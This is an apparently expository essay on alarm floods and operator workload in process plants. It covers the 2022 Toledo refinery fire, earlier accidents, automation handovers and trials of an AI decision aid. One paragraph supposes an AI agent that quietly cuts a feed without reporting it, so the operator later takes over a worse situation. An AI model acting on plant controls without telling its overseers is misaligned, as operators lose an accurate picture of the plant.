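The ASM Consortium considered the EEMUA targets quite aggressive, so it commissioned research on human performance, according to Metzger's *ASM Alarm Management Guidelines and ISA-18.2*. Reising, Downs and Bayn published that research in 2004. They modelled how operators respond to alarms and found the targets appropriate for an operator's workload. This supports the guidance, but the results of any such model depend on the response time assumed for each alarm. In *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, VanCamp (2016) writes that more research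 on human performance is needed to validate the published targets.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all alarms as equal. Hollifield, in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, describes a tank with three inlets and three outlets. A high level could mean too much flow in any inlet, too little in any outlet, or some combination of these, which gives 63 possibilities. The operator has to compare the flows with what they should be at that moment, and Hollifield estimates that he or she might manage only a few such alarms in an hour. When the alarm is for a stopped pump, the operator restarts it or starts the spare, and can deal with several such alarms in ten minutes. Hollifield thinks operators can handle ten alarms in ten minutes for short periods if the alarms are simple.

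An operator who answers an alarm in 19 to 26 seconds has time to recognise it and make a familiar response, but hardly enough time to compare six flows. The COP experiments also gave participants no other duties, so Strobhar and Harvey describe the result as an upper limit. During a real upset, the operator also has to monitor and control the rest of the unit and talk to the outside operators. The experiments are good evidence that trained people can answer 15 or 20 simple alarms in ten minutes for an hour, but they don't establish how many alarms an operator can diagnose.

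Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes a later, more realistic experiment by the COP. Real operators responded to a malfunction in a detailed simulation of part of an ethylene plant. The experiment was designed to test whether alarm management and automated responses to upsets help, not to find a maximum alarm rate.

The worst alarm floods are too much for an operator whether the limit is 10 or 25 alarms in ten minutes. *Improved Process Performance Using "Best Practices" in Alarm Management* (Hewitt and Andow, 2009) presents 90 months of data from 37 operator consoles at ASM Consortium sites. No console stayed below 10 alarms in ten minutes for the whole period, and 60% exceeded 100 at least once.

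### Making sense of a larger flood

The ASM Consortium tested operators at alarm rates closer to those of real floods. In 2007 and 2008, 45 operators from four Sasol plants in South Africa each worked through six simulated floods lasting eight to ten minutes. The floods averaged 110 alarms in ten minutes, about 30 of them distinct. The operators had to say where in the plant the problem was, which alarms were the key ones and what abnormal conditions had caused them. This task covers identification and much of diagnosis, but the operators did not have to correct anything.

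The operators used a traditional alarm list and two new displays. Both new displays had an overview that showed alarms as symbols in a panel for each equipment area, and one arranged the symbols along a timeline. The researchers taught every operator to use the overview to pick an area, filter the list to that area, look for a pattern, record the diagnosis and then acknowledge all of the area's alarms together.

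Operators who followed the strategy more closely scored better, and the benefit was larger with the timeline than with the traditional list. This correlation may partly reflect better operators adopting the strategy more quickly. The journal paper *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries through alarm summary display* (Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues, 2014) compares the list and the timeline display using 24 certified operators. With the timeline display and the strategy, operators responded to more process events and gave fewer false responses than with the list. Laberge and colleagues credit the display and the training together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

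Many operators in the Sasol trial went back to working from one long list of everything despite the training, which had given them no feedback on their performance. Chemical Processing reports that some thought they were doing better without the strategy because they were aware of fewer alarms. They didn't know what they had missed, which is a problem for any benchmark that relies on asking operators how well they cope.

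Sasol then installed the timeline display in a control room for three months. Half of the operators on one console and all of those on the other chose it over the old list for their normal shifts. Sasol later adopted the display, which suggests it was useful in daily work, but voluntary use does not measure how operators perform in a flood.

### A simple model of workload

A small calculation helps to reconcile these results. Define the operator's load as the number of alarms arriving per minute, λ, multiplied by the minutes of attention that each one needs, *s*:

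$$\text{load} = \lambda s$$

A load of 1 means that alarms take up all of the operator's time. Suppose that alarms arrive at random, that the time each one needs also varies randomly around *s* (an exponential distribution, in the standard version), and that the operator handles them one at a time in order of arrival. Queueing theory then gives the mean time from an alarm's arrival to the end of the response:

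$$T = \frac{s}{1 - \text{load}}$$

Suppose each response takes one minute of work on average. At five alarms per ten minutes, the load is 0.5 and the mean time to completion is two minutes, one of waiting and one of work. At nine alarms per ten minutes, the load is 0.9 and the mean time to completion is ten minutes, nine of them waiting, so an 80% increase in the alarm rate makes responses take five times as long.

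An average of ten minutes also hides some much longer delays. In this model, the share of alarms that take longer than *t* minutes is

$$e^{-t/T}$$

At a load of 0.9, about one alarm in seven takes more than 20 minutes, compared with practically none at a load of 0.5. Twenty minutes is the lower end of the recommended minimum response time for an alarm that counts as a safety layer.

Above a load of 1, the backlog grows for as long as the flood lasts, so no stable average exists. If 15 alarms arrive every ten minutes and each takes one minute to handle, the operator completes ten and the other five join the backlog. After an hour, 30 alarms are waiting, and a new one has to wait half an hour.

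These averages describe a load that has continued for a long time. At a load of 0.9, a queue that starts empty would take hours to build up to the ten-minute average. An alarm rate that looks harmless in a ten-minute experiment can therefore cause serious delays over a shift.

The same arithmetic roughly fits the COP experiment with working operators. At 15 alarms in ten minutes and 19 seconds per alarm, the load was about 0.48. At 30 alarms, the same speed would have given a load of 0.95, just within the operators' capacity. But they slowed to almost 26 seconds per alarm, which raised the load to about 1.3, and a queue developed. These figures treat the reported times as working time. If the times include waiting, the true load was lower. Extrapolating from operators' speed at the moderate rate would have overestimated how many alarms they could handle.

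Counting alarms is a poor way to estimate an operator's workload. In the table below, the alarm rate is always ten in ten minutes. The assumed response times are 30 seconds for a stopped pump, 12 minutes to diagnose Hollifield's tank, and 5 minutes to diagnose a fault whose ten alarms take 5 seconds each to read.

| Ten alarms in 10 minutes | Work for the operator | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Ten stopped pumps | 5 minutes | 0.5 |
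| Nine stopped pumps and one high tank level | 16.5 minutes | 1.65 |
| Ten alarms that the operator recognises as one fault | 5.8 minutes | 0.58 |

One difficult alarm can overload an operator who was coping comfortably. Ten alarms from one fault may be manageable, though, if the operator sees that they belong together, and the Sasol strategy of looking at one area at a time should help with that. Other duties also add to the load. If phone calls and routine adjustments take up half of the operator's time, ten stopped pumps are enough to bring the total load to 1.

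### What operators do when they cannot keep up

Operators don't answer alarms strictly in the order they arrive. At some point they leave alarms unanswered, so a real backlog doesn't grow forever.

Many operators triage alarms by priority. In the COP experiment, they answered high- and medium-priority alarms in about the same time at every alarm rate by spending less time on low-priority ones. This can work well. At 30 alarms in ten minutes with the recommended mix, only six are high or medium priority. At 26 seconds each, those six take about a quarter of the operator's time, so the operator can handle all of them while the low-priority alarms pile up.

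But triage depends on the priorities being right. VanCamp shows an example in which high-priority alarms far outnumber low-priority ones, so an operator learns very little from an alarm's priority. A low-priority alarm may also be the best clue to the cause of the upset. Triage is also hard to reconcile with Moray and Rotenberg's finding that people finish dealing with one fault before turning to another. The results may differ because the COP alarms took only seconds to handle, so an urgent one never had to wait long for the operator to become free. An operator 12 minutes into a difficult diagnosis might not switch so readily.

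An operator who accepts 50 alarms without reading them stops the noise but still has the same faults to deal with. An acceptance time in the DCS log is therefore weak evidence that anyone understood the alarm.

Operators also skip alarms they don't believe. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites a proposal that after a false alarm, people's first thought when the same alarm sounds again is that it is false, and that their distrust grows with each repetition. Repeated alarms from a noisy sensor could therefore make an operator less responsive to that sensor even after the flood is over.

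Estimates of how many alarms operators miss usually assume a limit on how many they can handle. Hollifield describes a week with two floods, one of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and one of 134 in 30 minutes. Counting every alarm above ten per ten minutes as likely missed gives a total of 182. With a limit of 20, the same method would give roughly 112, and neither figure is based on observing the operators.

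Observing each operator directly might eventually work better than setting one alarm limit for everyone. Amazu (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, found some measures of operator behaviour that predict a correct alarm response. If a plant could track such measures in real time, it could offer help when an operator starts to struggle, whether at eight alarms in ten minutes or at 25.

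## Alarm floods in accidents: the 2022 Toledo refinery fire and earlier cases

On 20 September 2022, operators at one console of a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, faced an alarm flood that lasted almost 12 hours, until a fire at 6:46 p.m. killed two of their colleagues. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reconstructs the day almost minute by minute, with alarm counts, so readers can distinguish the flood's effects from problems that had other causes.

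### From a water valve to a shutdown

The first mistake came on 19 September, a quiet night at the refinery. The refinery's crude tower splits crude oil into products. The lightest liquid, a flammable one called naphtha, collects in an overhead drum with some water beneath it. At about 7:10 p.m., an operator partly closed the drum's water outlet to send more water to another unit. The valve was in manual mode, so no controller corrected the rising water level. An alarm sounded at 10:40, and an operator acknowledged it.

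An hour later the water reading levelled off at 69%, because water had reached the top of the naphtha outlet pipe and was spilling into the naphtha. The refinery had changed the level sensor that summer, and nobody had told the operators that water would now spill over at a reading of 69% instead of 100%. The console averaged fewer than ten alarms an hour that day, so an alarm flood can't explain why the operators missed the overflow.

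The water disturbed the units downstream. By morning, surges of liquid had raised the pressure in the hydrotreater, which removes sulfur from naphtha. A relief valve was opening and closing so violently that it shook the pipes. At 7:48 a.m. the outside operators asked to bypass that section. The coordinator in the control room agreed at 7:55, but a leak had started a minute earlier and the operators could no longer reach the bypass valve. At 8:12 a drain line broke off. About 29 tonnes of naphtha escaped without catching fire, and the crew shut the hydrotreater down.

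The crude tower kept running, but its naphtha could now flow only into a storage line that was too small to handle an upset. Operators had also bypassed the gas plant, which normally uses some of the naphtha to remove sulfur from gas, by stopping its naphtha supply and opening a gas line around it. However, they left the usual gas inlet open. This created an open path from the gas plant's absorber tower to the fuel gas drum, which mixes gas for the furnaces and boilers and should contain almost no liquid.

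During the day shift, the crude tower's pressure rose above the relief valves' lowest setting 11 times, and its high-pressure alarm stayed on for about eight hours. Between 3 and 4 p.m., managers and engineers discussed shutting the tower down or putting it on circulation, in which the feed stops and the oil already inside keeps moving. They decided to do neither, and one of them summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it.

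### The last hour

Two operators ran the console that night. One had worked it alone for less than a month, and the other, who had six years' experience, had come in to help. At 4:56 p.m. one of them cut off the light crude oil in the tower's feed to reduce naphtha production. A second pump automatically sped up and replaced the light crude with heavy crude. This abrupt change reached the tower about 40 minutes later and raised its temperatures, and the overhead drum went from 47% to 89% full in about five minutes.

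At 5:41 the operators opened the valve from the overhead drum to the idle gas plant. They feared the drum would overflow and trip a compressor, and they could see a vessel beyond the gas plant was only 36% full. They didn't know that the day shift had closed the line between the absorber tower and that vessel. With the line closed, the naphtha filled the absorber. The absorber's two high-level alarms sounded at 5:53, and an operator shelved them at 6:06. At about 6:09 naphtha began flowing through the open gas line into the fuel gas drum.

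The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. It was a high-priority alarm with its own colour, but an operator did not radio the outside operators about it until 6:17 (6:16 in the investigators' detailed timeline). In the meantime the console received 55 alarms, about one every eight or nine seconds.

The outside operators found liquid above the top of the drum's sight glass, and the control room told them to drain it "as fast as you guys can". They opened drains to the flare system and the sewer. By 6:20 naphtha was reaching a furnace, and at 6:27 the coordinator ordered the refinery shut down. Two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, stayed at the drum and began releasing liquid onto the ground. Just before 6:39 they removed the cover from a larger valve. They may have thought the liquid was the non-flammable mixture of water and amine (a gas-treating chemical) that usually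 collected there.

Some of the information reaching the control room was misleading. The refinery had calibrated one of the drum's two level sensors for the heavier amine mixture, so its reading stuck at 67% while the drum overflowed. When the brothers opened a small valve beside that sensor, the reading fell to zero, and an operator radioed that the level might be dropping. At 6:39 a gas detector near the drum showed that vapour in the air had reached the lowest concentration that can burn. A configuration error had disabled the detector's alarm in the control room, so the operators, who were receiving dozens of other alarms every ten minutes, did not receive that warning. The vapour ignited at 6:46, probably at a furnace. Nobody closed the valve feeding the overflow until 7:04.

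### What the operators missed

From 6:50 a.m. to 6:49 p.m., the console recorded 3,712 alarms, an average of 52 per ten minutes. On the night shift before the fire, the count ranged from 24 to 281 alarms per ten minutes, and after the operators opened the valve at 5:41, it never fell below 48.

The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes, which sounded 22 times in one minute, was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum. Only gas normally flowed through that line, so the alarm was a clue to where the liquid was coming from, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. Because the alarm was repeating about every three seconds, it may well have looked like the result of a faulty sensor.

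One operator remembered feeling "very overwhelmed" at this point: "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in". In manual mode, the operators had to do the automatic controllers' work as well as answer the alarms. The experiments on alarm rates did not include this extra work.

The seven-minute wait for the radio call is the clearest sign of overload, but it probably wasn't the most serious mistake. After the call, the outside operators started to drain the drum while naphtha kept flowing towards it at more than 18,700 barrels a day, the most the flow meter could show. The drain to the flare system could remove only about 9,800 barrels a day, and the sewer drain perhaps another 15,600. An earlier call would have started the draining sooner, but the reliable remedy was to close the valve that stayed open for 83 minutes on the line from the overhead drum.

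To do that in time, an operator had to work out where the liquid was coming from. Naphtha reached the first furnace about ten minutes after the drum's alarm, which is half the shortest time that Akintoye and Harrow cite for an alarm that counts as a safety layer. The operators had longer to prevent the deaths, because the brothers opened the larger valve only almost half an hour after the alarm. On an evening with few other alarms, that should have been long enough to find the source.

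### How a monthly average hides a day like this

The console met BP's alarm targets in January and February 2022. The table compares those months with the day of the fire and the day before. It also includes a hypothetical month that combines 29 and a half days at January's alarm rates with half a day of the Toledo alarm flood, up to the fire.

| Period | Average alarms per hour | Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms |
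|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 4.85 | 0.18% |
| February 2022 | 5.65 | 0.30% |
| 19 September 2022 | 9.46 | 0.69% |
| 20 September 2022 | 254.50 | 68.75% |
| Invented month with the flood | 9.9 | 1.75% |

The average alarm rate in the invented month is about the same as on the quiet day before the fire. BP graded alarm performance as "target", "improving" or "challenging". August 2022 had higher figures than the invented month in both columns, and BP rated it "improving". On these measures, BP would therefore have given the middle grade to a month with a 12-hour flood.

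Monitoring against the 1% limit in ISA-18.2 would have detected this flood, but too late to help. The console had used up the 7.2 hours of flood time allowed for the month by around 2:30 p.m. on the day of the fire. If the crude tower had stabilized then, the console could still have met the limit, and the monthly figure would have given managers no reason to investigate the flood.

Monthly figures have some use. They put July 2022, when the refinery was restarting after months of maintenance, in the worst grade, with 13% of the time in flood. BP's rules required weekly reviews and an action plan for that grade. But a high figure during a restart is easy to blame on the restart, and the CSB warns that such months may be unrepresentative.

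The CSB asked ISA to add targets for single alarm floods to ISA-18.2, including at least a peak alarm rate that would require a plant to act. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) reports that ISA said it intended to do this and supplied a plan and a timetable. The recommendation was still open in May 2025. ISA had already planned to start on the next version of the standard in 2023, before the recommendation. No new edition seems to have appeared by May 2026, when a standards catalogue still listed ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) as current.

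The refinery's new owner, the Ohio Refining Company, moved faster. It issued an alarm policy in June 2023 that still judged floods by the percentage of time they took up each month. After the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) objected, the company adopted EEMUA 191's guidance for upsets and began measuring floods daily as well as monthly. Engineers now review the alarms whenever a console exceeds a set number in ten minutes. The CSB's December 2024 *Recommendation Status Change Summary* on these changes reports that rationalization has significantly improved the console's alarm performance, but gives no figures.

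### Would fewer alarms have been enough?

The 765 alarms in the last 75 minutes average 102 every ten minutes. The table applies the workload formula from the previous section to that rate and to the two lower rates from earlier, one leaving out the six most frequent alarms and the other counting each alarm tag only once. It assumes 26 seconds per alarm, roughly the average for experienced operators at the highest alarm rate in the Center for Operator Performance experiment. A load of 1 means that alarms take up all of one person's time.

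| Alarms shown | Per 10 minutes | Load for one operator | Load for each of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 765 | 102 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Without the six most frequent | 54 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Each tag once | 27 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Even without the six most frequent alarms, two operators would have had more than they could answer. If no alarm had repeated, they might have kept up, but only if every alarm was simple and they had little else to do. But they were running a distillation tower largely by hand, and at least one alarm needed diagnosis.

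Removing the six alarms would also have removed the best clue, the high-flow alarm from the gas plant, which was the most frequent of the six. A deadband or off-delay would have been safer, since the alarm would have sounded once and stayed on. Even then, an operator would have had to pick it out from about 200 others and realise that a line meant for gas was carrying liquid.

The refinery's changes after the fire include a new alarm that sounds when readings from the fuel gas drum's two level sensors differ by more than 10%, a strong sign that the liquid is a hydrocarbon such as naphtha and not the amine mixture. This alarm could have warned the operators that the liquid was dangerous, but it adds to the total number of alarms, and they might have missed it too in a flood of 100 every ten minutes.

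### The other causes

Steve Owens, chairperson of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, said in a 2024 press release that "nearly everything that could go wrong did go wrong." The board's investigation lists the alarm flood as one of five contributing causes, which it does not rank. The others are missing safeguards against overflow, the failure to shut down or circulate, poor policies for abnormal situations, and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. One way to compare them is to ask which single change would have prevented the fire without relying on an alert operator.

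An automatic valve closure would probably have done so. In 2016, during the design of the gas plant, BP reviewers deleted a function that would have shut the naphtha valve when the absorber tower got too full. According to the project notes, the function was good design but a relief valve was sufficient. The relief valve protected the tower from bursting but could not stop naphtha from leaving through the gas line, a route the reviewers had not considered. The furnaces had a safety instrumented system, but it could act only after liquid had entered the fuel gas pipes.

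The refinery had no automatic closure to prevent this overflow, so it counted an operator's response to a high-level alarm as one of its safeguards. An alarm flood was especially dangerous because it weakened one of the few protections left.

Shutting down the crude tower in the morning would also have prevented the fire. The new owner's procedure requires operators to shut the tower down or put it on circulation at set pressure limits, and the CSB calculates that it would have required one or the other before noon. A shutdown sets off its own burst of alarms, but the unit would have been in a safe state by the time the night shift arrived. One operator thought of that evening's trouble as a "normal upset". The CSB wants the refinery to tell staff clearly that they can stop unsafe work, particularly during an alarm flood, which would make the flood itself a reason to shut down.

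Poor communication between shifts made the operators' task harder. The night shift did not receive the advice from the afternoon meeting to lower the furnace temperature. One operator was told at handover to restore the tower's cooling flows, and neither operator knew that the gas plant's outlet was closed. The overflow would probably have happened even with the outlet open, as it had in 2019, but it would have taken longer.

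In that 2019 incident, the refinery lost steam, the overhead drum filled, and an operator opened the same valve. Naphtha overflowed by the same route into the fuel gas drum. Operators traced the source and cut the flow before naphtha reached the furnaces, so the diagnosis was possible during a refinery-wide upset. Only an alarm count for that day would show whether they faced a lighter alarm flood than in 2022. BP's investigation led only to measures against a blockage elsewhere in the gas plant, and BP did not effectively inform operators about the incident. Someone who knew about it might have recognised the 2022 overflow at once, which would have shortened the diagnosis even with the same number of alarms.

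The effect of the alarm flood is harder to establish than the effect of the missing valve closure. The CSB says the operators might have found the source if they had been less overloaded, which is plausible given the ignored high-flow alarm and the late radio call. But an operator responded to the absorber's high-level alarms by shelving them. The operators had sent naphtha there on purpose, so they may have expected those alarms. Fewer alarms alone would not have shown them that the outlet was closed or that the gas line was open.

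### Texas City, Milford Haven and Three Mile Island

BP had already had a fatal overflow at its Texas City refinery in 2005. Operators overfilled a tower during a restart, and the explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. One high-level alarm on the tower had stayed on throughout the restart, and another, on the drum that received the overflow, never sounded. Reducing the number of alarms would have fixed neither problem. The CSB recommended a display that compares the flow into a unit with the flow out, so that operators can see liquid building up. In 2022, Toledo had no such display for the absorber tower or the fuel gas drum.

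The case closest to Toledo happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Lightning started a fire and upset several units. Operators kept one of them running, and hours later it released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded and injured 26 people. The HSE's investigation report, published in 1997, found that a valve was stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, so a column kept filling. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or about 250 in ten minutes, close to Toledo's peak of 281. The HSE, too, called for displays that compare what enters a unit with what leaves it.

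The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 shows that alarm floods are older than the DCS. The plant's control room had panels of individually wired alarm lamps, so adding an alarm took some effort. Even so, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones, according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

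A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a light on the panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the flow, and part of the core melted.

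## Handovers between automation and the operator

The operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood the state of the reactor when they took over from automatic pumps. Any handover, the transfer of control from automation to a person or back, carries some risk of such a misunderstanding. The risk is greatest when the automation has just failed, because the operator has to find out what the plant is doing while controlling it.

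### How a controller runs out of range

The drum is again half full, with its high alarm at 80% and its trip at 90%, but this time a strainer in the outlet pipe slowly clogs instead of the outlet valve jamming. Assume the clean outlet passes 1,000 gallons a minute with the valve fully open, flow is proportional to the valve opening, and clogging removes 5% of the original capacity every hour. The drum has to pass 500 gallons a minute, so the valve starts half open.

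| Time since clogging began | Outlet capacity left | Valve opening | Drum level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 hours 52 minutes | 46% | 100% | 80% (alarm) |
| 11 hours | 45% | 100% | 90% (trip) |

For ten hours, the controller opens the valve a little further whenever the level starts to rise, which keeps the trend flat. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can no longer compensate. The outflow drops below the inflow, the level rises, and the alarm sounds 52 minutes later. An operator who watches only the level gets eight minutes' warning of a fault that has been growing for almost eleven hours.

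Nothing indicates when the controller can no longer control the process. It stays in automatic with its output at fully open, so an operator who switches it to manual takes over a valve that can't open any further. Cutting the feed by about 9% would stop the rise for the moment, but the operator first has to realise that the outlet valve can't help.

The valve position showed the fault all along. An alert at 80% open would have come 3 hours and 22 minutes before the level alarm. But valves also open wide for ordinary reasons, such as a rise in production, so alerts like this on hundreds of loops would give the operator much more to read.

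A failed sensor causes a more abrupt handover. Engineers commonly configure the DCS to switch a loop to manual when its measurement goes bad and to leave the valve where it was. The drum level then stays steady only while the inflow stays the same. If the inflow rises by 10%, the level climbs a foot every seven and a half minutes. The high alarm can't sound if it depends on the failed sensor, so the first sign of the rising level may be the trip, which has its own sensor.

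An AI agent that changes setpoints could prolong the compensation. If it cut the feed by 10% when the valve ran out of range, the drum would hold its level for about another hour. That may well be the right action, but if the agent doesn't report it, the operator eventually takes over a drum with a more badly clogged outlet and a feed that the agent has already reduced.

### Bainbridge's argument

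In the classic paper on this problem, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with the human operator that it was meant to remove. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the operator with the rest, including the abnormal conditions that nobody could specify.

The operator then has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm system therefore has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm system fails. She also wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes the failure causes, which is the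 hidden compensation in the drum example.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and up-to-date knowledge of the plant. An operator who has been controlling the process already has that knowledge, but one who has been monitoring it has to build it up. Bainbridge noted that process operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant, whereas in the case of the clogged drum the operator has eight minutes. Takeovers also happen when something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

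The parts of this argument have very different amounts of evidence behind them. The loss of skill is the hardest part to test in a process plant, because a researcher would have to follow the same operators for years as automation took over their work, and compare them with operators who kept it. Such direct measurements seem to be scarce. Many plants also still run some of their loops by hand, so their operators keep getting some practice. AI agents may reduce that practice, because they would take over tasks like starting a standby pump or adjusting a setpoint in a mild upset, which also prepare operators for a severe one.

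*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the habit of treating variation in what people do as a liability to eliminate or control, and argues that few of the common remedies would work without that variation. In the drum example, an operator who cuts the feed because the outlet valve is useless departs from the usual response to a high level, and strict procedures might make that less likely.

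### Does more automation make failures worse?

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments to test part of this. It ranked systems by degree of automation, which is higher when a system covers a later stage of the work or leaves the person less to do within a stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

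More automation improved performance while it worked and, less clearly, reduced workload. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it tended to perform worse and had lower situation awareness. These harms were most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. Johnson (2025) summarises the same trade-off for industrial systems.

That boundary divides the four places where AI can enter process control. Predicting and sorting alarms falls on the safer side. Advising the operator to cut the feed falls on the other side, so advisory mode might reduce the operator's situation awareness even though a person still makes the change.

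Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results, including those of the 18 experiments, carry over to complex workplaces. In a reply to another researcher, they argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on levels of automation shouldn't be expected to predict how people will perform in a control room. This is a fair objection, since a refinery operator has years of experience and colleagues to ask, which could make a failure less serious, but also manages hundreds of connected loops, which could make it worse.

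Research on driving suggests that the loss of awareness depends on what people do with the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, reports that drivers' awareness deteriorates when they take up other tasks. An operator whose drum is under automatic control will probably attend to other equipment. This is useful work, but it leaves the operator knowing less about the drum when it needs attention again.

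Automation may not reduce workload either. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some studies finding about the same workload as in manual driving.

### The Turin and Dublin experiments

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers in Turin and Dublin tested handovers in a simulated control room. In each scenario, automatic control or the equipment it depends on fails, and the participant has to take over. The 92 volunteers had an average age of 25 and were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23. After training, each volunteer ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant.

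| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Everyone faced the same three scenarios, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes:

- **Tank pressure.** The automatic control of the nitrogen that keeps a methanol tank at pressure fails. The participant has to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow.
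- **Nitrogen supply.** The main nitrogen supply fails. The backup takes two minutes to start, and meanwhile the participant has to slow a pump so that the tank pressure falls less quickly.
- **Reactor cooling.** A temperature controller fails, the manual control doesn't work either, and an alarm flood follows. The participant has to stop the reactor from overheating while an outside operator makes the repair.

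Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, explain how the aid works. It uses a probabilistic model, built largely from the plant's physical equations, to check whether the readings make sense together. In the tank scenario, the control is set to automatic, so the nitrogen flow should be normal, but it is low. For a set of readings *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, the aid measures the conflict as

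$$\text{conflict} = \log\frac{P(e_1)\,P(e_2)\cdots P(e_n)}{P(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n)}$$

A positive value means the combination is less likely than it would be if the readings were independent. The aid then looks for a fault that would explain the conflict, forecasts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps, and recommends the actions with the best expected outcome.

For the tank, the model recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by trial and error in simulation, narrowed this to 5.6. If that program suggests a value outside the model's range, the aid shows the range instead.

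### What the aid changed

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared people who had the aid with people who didn't. The study had 48 participants, and the performance results cover 21 from each group. Its "reaction time" runs from the fault until the participant switches the failed loop to manual, so it is in effect a takeover time.

| Scenario | Average takeover time without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
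| Tank pressure | 276 s | 107 s |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 s | 63 s |
| Reactor cooling, with alarm flood | 190 s | 117 s |

The first two differences are large and statistically significant, but the third is not significant. For comparison, the drum with the jammed valve trips three minutes after the fault. The tasks are different, but an average of more than four minutes shows how much of the available time a takeover can use.

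It's less clear that the aid made people faster at taking over. Timing started when the fault occurred, and the aid could report a fault before any alarm sounded. Part of the gain must come from earlier notice, and the published averages don't separate this from quicker action. The times also varied widely. In the tank scenario, the standard deviation with the aid was 131 seconds, more than the average of 107 seconds, so some participants must have taken far longer than the average.

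Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the aid reduced workload, but their evidence is thin. Participants rated their workload on the standard NASA-TLX questionnaire, and overall scores did not differ significantly with and without the aid. Of the questionnaire's six parts, only frustration was lower with the aid. Heart rates were also somewhat lower, but the difference was borderline significant.

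They also report a loss of situation awareness, but the method has a problem. The groups did not differ on a questionnaire they filled in after each scenario. They differed only when researchers asked questions during the scenario and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Participants without the aid were asked which alarm they should check first and why, while those with the aid were asked what the aid was about. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) add in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that the questions began around the sixth minute for many participants but as early as the second for those with the aid. These differences in content and timing could produce lower scores even if both groups understood the plant equally well.

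The eye-tracking data give some independent support for a change in attention. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) found that people with the aid looked more at its suggestions, looked less at the procedures, and opened fewer of the detailed plant displays. This could mean that they knew less about the plant, or that they wasted less time looking in the wrong place. The paper's abstract mentions increased situation awareness, but its results show lower scores with the aid. On average, the plant ended up in nearly the same condition in both groups, so faster takeovers did not clearly lead to safer outcomes.

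An earlier experiment, which Abbas and colleagues summarise, found a similar benefit. Thirty-two graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for a fault in a simulated nuclear plant. They made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time to decide. But according to Mietkiewicz and colleagues, the experiment did not measure situation awareness, so it can't show whether using the system reduced it.

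Several participants in Turin didn't notice the aid's suggestions immediately, and others skipped steps. Some tried to follow the aid and the procedures together, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the aid. Many relied on the on-screen procedures instead of the aid, and some turned to it only when short of time. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms.

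### When the flood arrives

Amazu's 2025 study uses data from 87 of the 92 participants, across all four groups, to try to predict from their behaviour who would respond correctly. It also shows more clearly where the aid stopped helping. Compared with on-screen procedures alone, the aid improved overall performance and reduced the number of alarms in the two simpler scenarios. In the flood, the only significant difference was that people with the aid acknowledged more alarms.

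Colouring the alarms by priority helped participants handle the flood. Those with coloured alarms and paper procedures let the reactor overheat less often than those with white alarms, although both groups had about the same number of alarms.

Amazu built two statistical models, and they disagree about which group had the best chance of success in the flood:

| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
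|---|---|---|
| White alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Coloured alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
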